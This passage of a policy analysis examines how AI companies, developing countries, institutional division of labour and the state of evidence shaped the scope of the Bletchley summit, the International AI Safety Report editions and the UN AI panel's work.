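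The clearest trace of AI companies' priorities in the documents is OpenAI's term "frontier AI". In September 2023, the UK renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce (Infosecurity Magazine). Critics thought AI companies liked the term because it would direct regulation at future models and spare the ones they were already selling. But the UK's looser definition brought GPT-4 into scope, so it worked against any company that wanted to protect its current products.

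*Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), a dossier from the campaign group The Citizens, reports that DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. Clifford was on leave from the company and returned after the summit. According to Tech Monitor, he thought the summit should admit only the companies building the most advanced models, because those posed the highest risk. Hassabis and Suleyman's investment gave Clifford a conflict of interest, which is a reason to look closely at his decisions, but it is not evidence that they asked him for anything.

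Some of the scientists involved disliked how prominent technology executives were. Helen Margetts, an Oxford political scientist, advised all three editions of the safety report. She told Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment’ or largely symbolic* (2024) that Sunak's public interview with Elon Musk made her uncomfortable because a national leader was asking a technology mogul questions instead of answering them.

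The safety report offers a rough test of company influence over a text:

| Edition | Company reviewers | Narrow AI | Sections on risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None | Excluded | 13 |
| January 2025 | 14 | Excluded | 13 |
| February 2026 | 18, including OpenAI for the first time | Excluded | 8 |

The team excluded narrow AI and covered loss of control before any company reviewed a draft. Companies reviewed both the widest and the narrowest full editions. Company review therefore explains little about scope, although it could have affected the wording of particular findings.

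### Whether a focus on catastrophe serves large AI companies

People who think that warnings about immensely powerful AI serve the companies building it usually give three reasons. The warnings make a company's products sound impressive, which attracts investors. They make its engineers seem indispensable as advisers to government. And they turn attention from harms that a court could deal with now to harms that may never happen.

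AlgorithmWatch, a European civil society group, makes a moderate version of the case in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making advanced future AI the only focus. It argues that the movements most concerned with such risks receive outsized resources because their ideas fit Silicon Valley's technological ambitions. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues find that, after the talk of a historic turning point, governments produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes. These measures seem far too weak for the dangers that governments had described. This might suit companies very well, since the grave warnings led to few binding rules.

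The philosophical analysis *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that critics often confuse correlation with causation. Large AI companies are prominent mainly because they were already rich and powerful. They would try to shape public debate in any case, as companies in other markets do. Talk of existential risk may also add to the reasons for regulating AI today.

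Recent events support this reply. In 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and a critic of regulation, called the charitable funding behind warnings of catastrophe "propaganda money", according to Fortune (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that political fundraising groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump have been attacking the AI safety community as "doomers". Companies would be unlikely to fund these attacks if the community's message reliably served them.

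The companies' interests may have changed since 2023, when warning about extinction had few consequences for a company. By 2026, California and New York had passed laws on catastrophic harm from frontier models, so such warnings could lead to legal duties. The critics may have been partly right about 2023, even if their argument does not fit 2026 well.

AI companies' interests also differ. Frank observed that scepticism at Bletchley about downloadable models was aimed almost entirely at Meta's Llama 2. A focus on misuse hurts a company that gives its models away and may help competitors that keep theirs private.

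The argument fits some of the documents' boundaries better than others. Excluding narrow AI mostly benefits banks, police forces and their software suppliers, and does little for OpenAI or Anthropic. The 2026 cuts fit the argument better because they removed copyright, privacy, energy use and market concentration, which are all awkward subjects for large developers. But the team kept cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which are also awkward, and there is no public evidence that any company asked for the cuts.

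### What developing countries asked for

The bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN negotiations is the Group of 77 (G77), which usually speaks jointly with China. Its public positions are fairly consistent:

- In June 2025, the G77 and China said they could not support the draft resolution on the UN panel. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation that followed the talks, reports that they wanted the new institutions to give priority to helping developing countries write their own AI policies.
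- That September, the G77 asked for scientific advice that would promote fair access to AI, technological autonomy and stronger national capacity.
- In February 2026, the G77 supported the Secretary-General's list of panel members and regretted that the appointments had gone to a vote.
- In May 2026, China’s Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for open-source AI and a central role for the UN, so that AI would not become "a game of the rich countries".

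The panel's preliminary report covers much of this, with detailed figures on computing power and a box on neglected languages. Shortly before its publication, the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) praised the choice of themes and asked for more on opportunities for development. In July 2026, the G77 said the report confirmed many concerns that developing countries had raised throughout the process.

The report matches the bloc's priorities well, but this does not prove that the bloc shaped it. The G77 did not get the channel it had wanted for government guidance, and the panel's members chose the subjects themselves. Their first brief was on loss of control, not on access or capacity. The bloc's influence is easier to see in the resolution, which its members helped to negotiate. A mandate that covers opportunities makes it natural to write about who misses out on them. Mandates and politics can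 therefore both explain the report's scope, since governments negotiate the mandates.

Some researchers argue that poorer countries still have too little say over AI safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) finds that only 26.8% of the African states it measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. The paper's proposals include protecting the rights of vulnerable people and testing models in more than 25 African languages. Its examples of risk are large-scale job losses and the manipulation of public opinion, which also appear in the 2026 safety report.

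*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) criticises the international network of AI safety institutes. Only two of the network's eleven members, Kenya and Singapore, are from the Global South, and none of the institutions has a mandate to monitor systems already in use. The paper wrongly describes the International AI Safety Report as the network's first report. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, before the network existed. The paper is right that the report focuses on advanced models, but the 2025 edition also had sections on bias and the global research divide. The criticism applies better to the 2026 edition.

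The mix of countries cannot explain the difference between those two editions. About 30 countries nominated advisers for each, and the lists are nearly the same except that the United States is missing from the 2026 list. The UN's Pulse Check survey is also evidence against the idea that only rich countries worry about loss of control.

### Division of labour and its limits

Several bodies explained their narrow scope as a division of labour before critics objected to it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts this explanation and describes Bletchley's focus on extreme risks as complementing wider work at the UN, the OECD and the G20.

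The summit also brought in countries that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. Frank lists nine: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Including them was a good reason to hold a new meeting. But the division of labour had a weakness, because the UK left most of the work on bias and mass automation to forums where most of these countries had no seat. Kenya, for example, had no vote at the OECD on how to record a biased hiring program.

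The UK government recorded that participants at the summit discussed developing countries that lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects. However, the participating countries did not include this among the subjects on which they agreed to work together.

Speed was another reason for separate institutions. Clifford told MPs that he worried about relying on the UN for the next summit because UN processes usually take a long time. Bengio's team produced its interim report in about six months. Dividing the work by speed makes some sense, but it does not prevent duplication. Once the UN panel could publish short briefs, it too wrote about loss of control, though it had barely mentioned copyright. If the institutions had divided up the subjects, the panel should have written more about copyright and less about loss of control.

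### The evidence itself

A body that sets its scope by "the state of the evidence" might concentrate on harms that researchers have established or, conversely, on those where uncertainty is greatest and a careful review would help most.

The first version fits the OECD's incident database, which records reported events, but it fits Bletchley less well. The UK made loss of control one of the summit's two main risks, although it was hotly disputed. It did not choose bias, which was well documented and which delegates discussed in the roundtable on AI and society. The second version fits Bletchley better and matches Clifford's argument that nobody knew what the next models would be able to do. It also fits most of the 2026 safety report, except the section on AI-generated fakes, where the evidence of harm was already strong.

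Evidence explains how bodies treated subjects within their scope better than it explains how they set that scope. By February 2026, for example, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio's team, which had found no strong evidence of such help in 2024, changed its assessment accordingly but continued to limit its scope to general-purpose AI.

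The available evidence also depends on money and institutions. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that industry funding already skews research towards commercial uses. A country without a testing institute will produce few studies of how AI fails in its own languages. A team that summarises published research can then leave out those failures even if nobody judged them unimportant.
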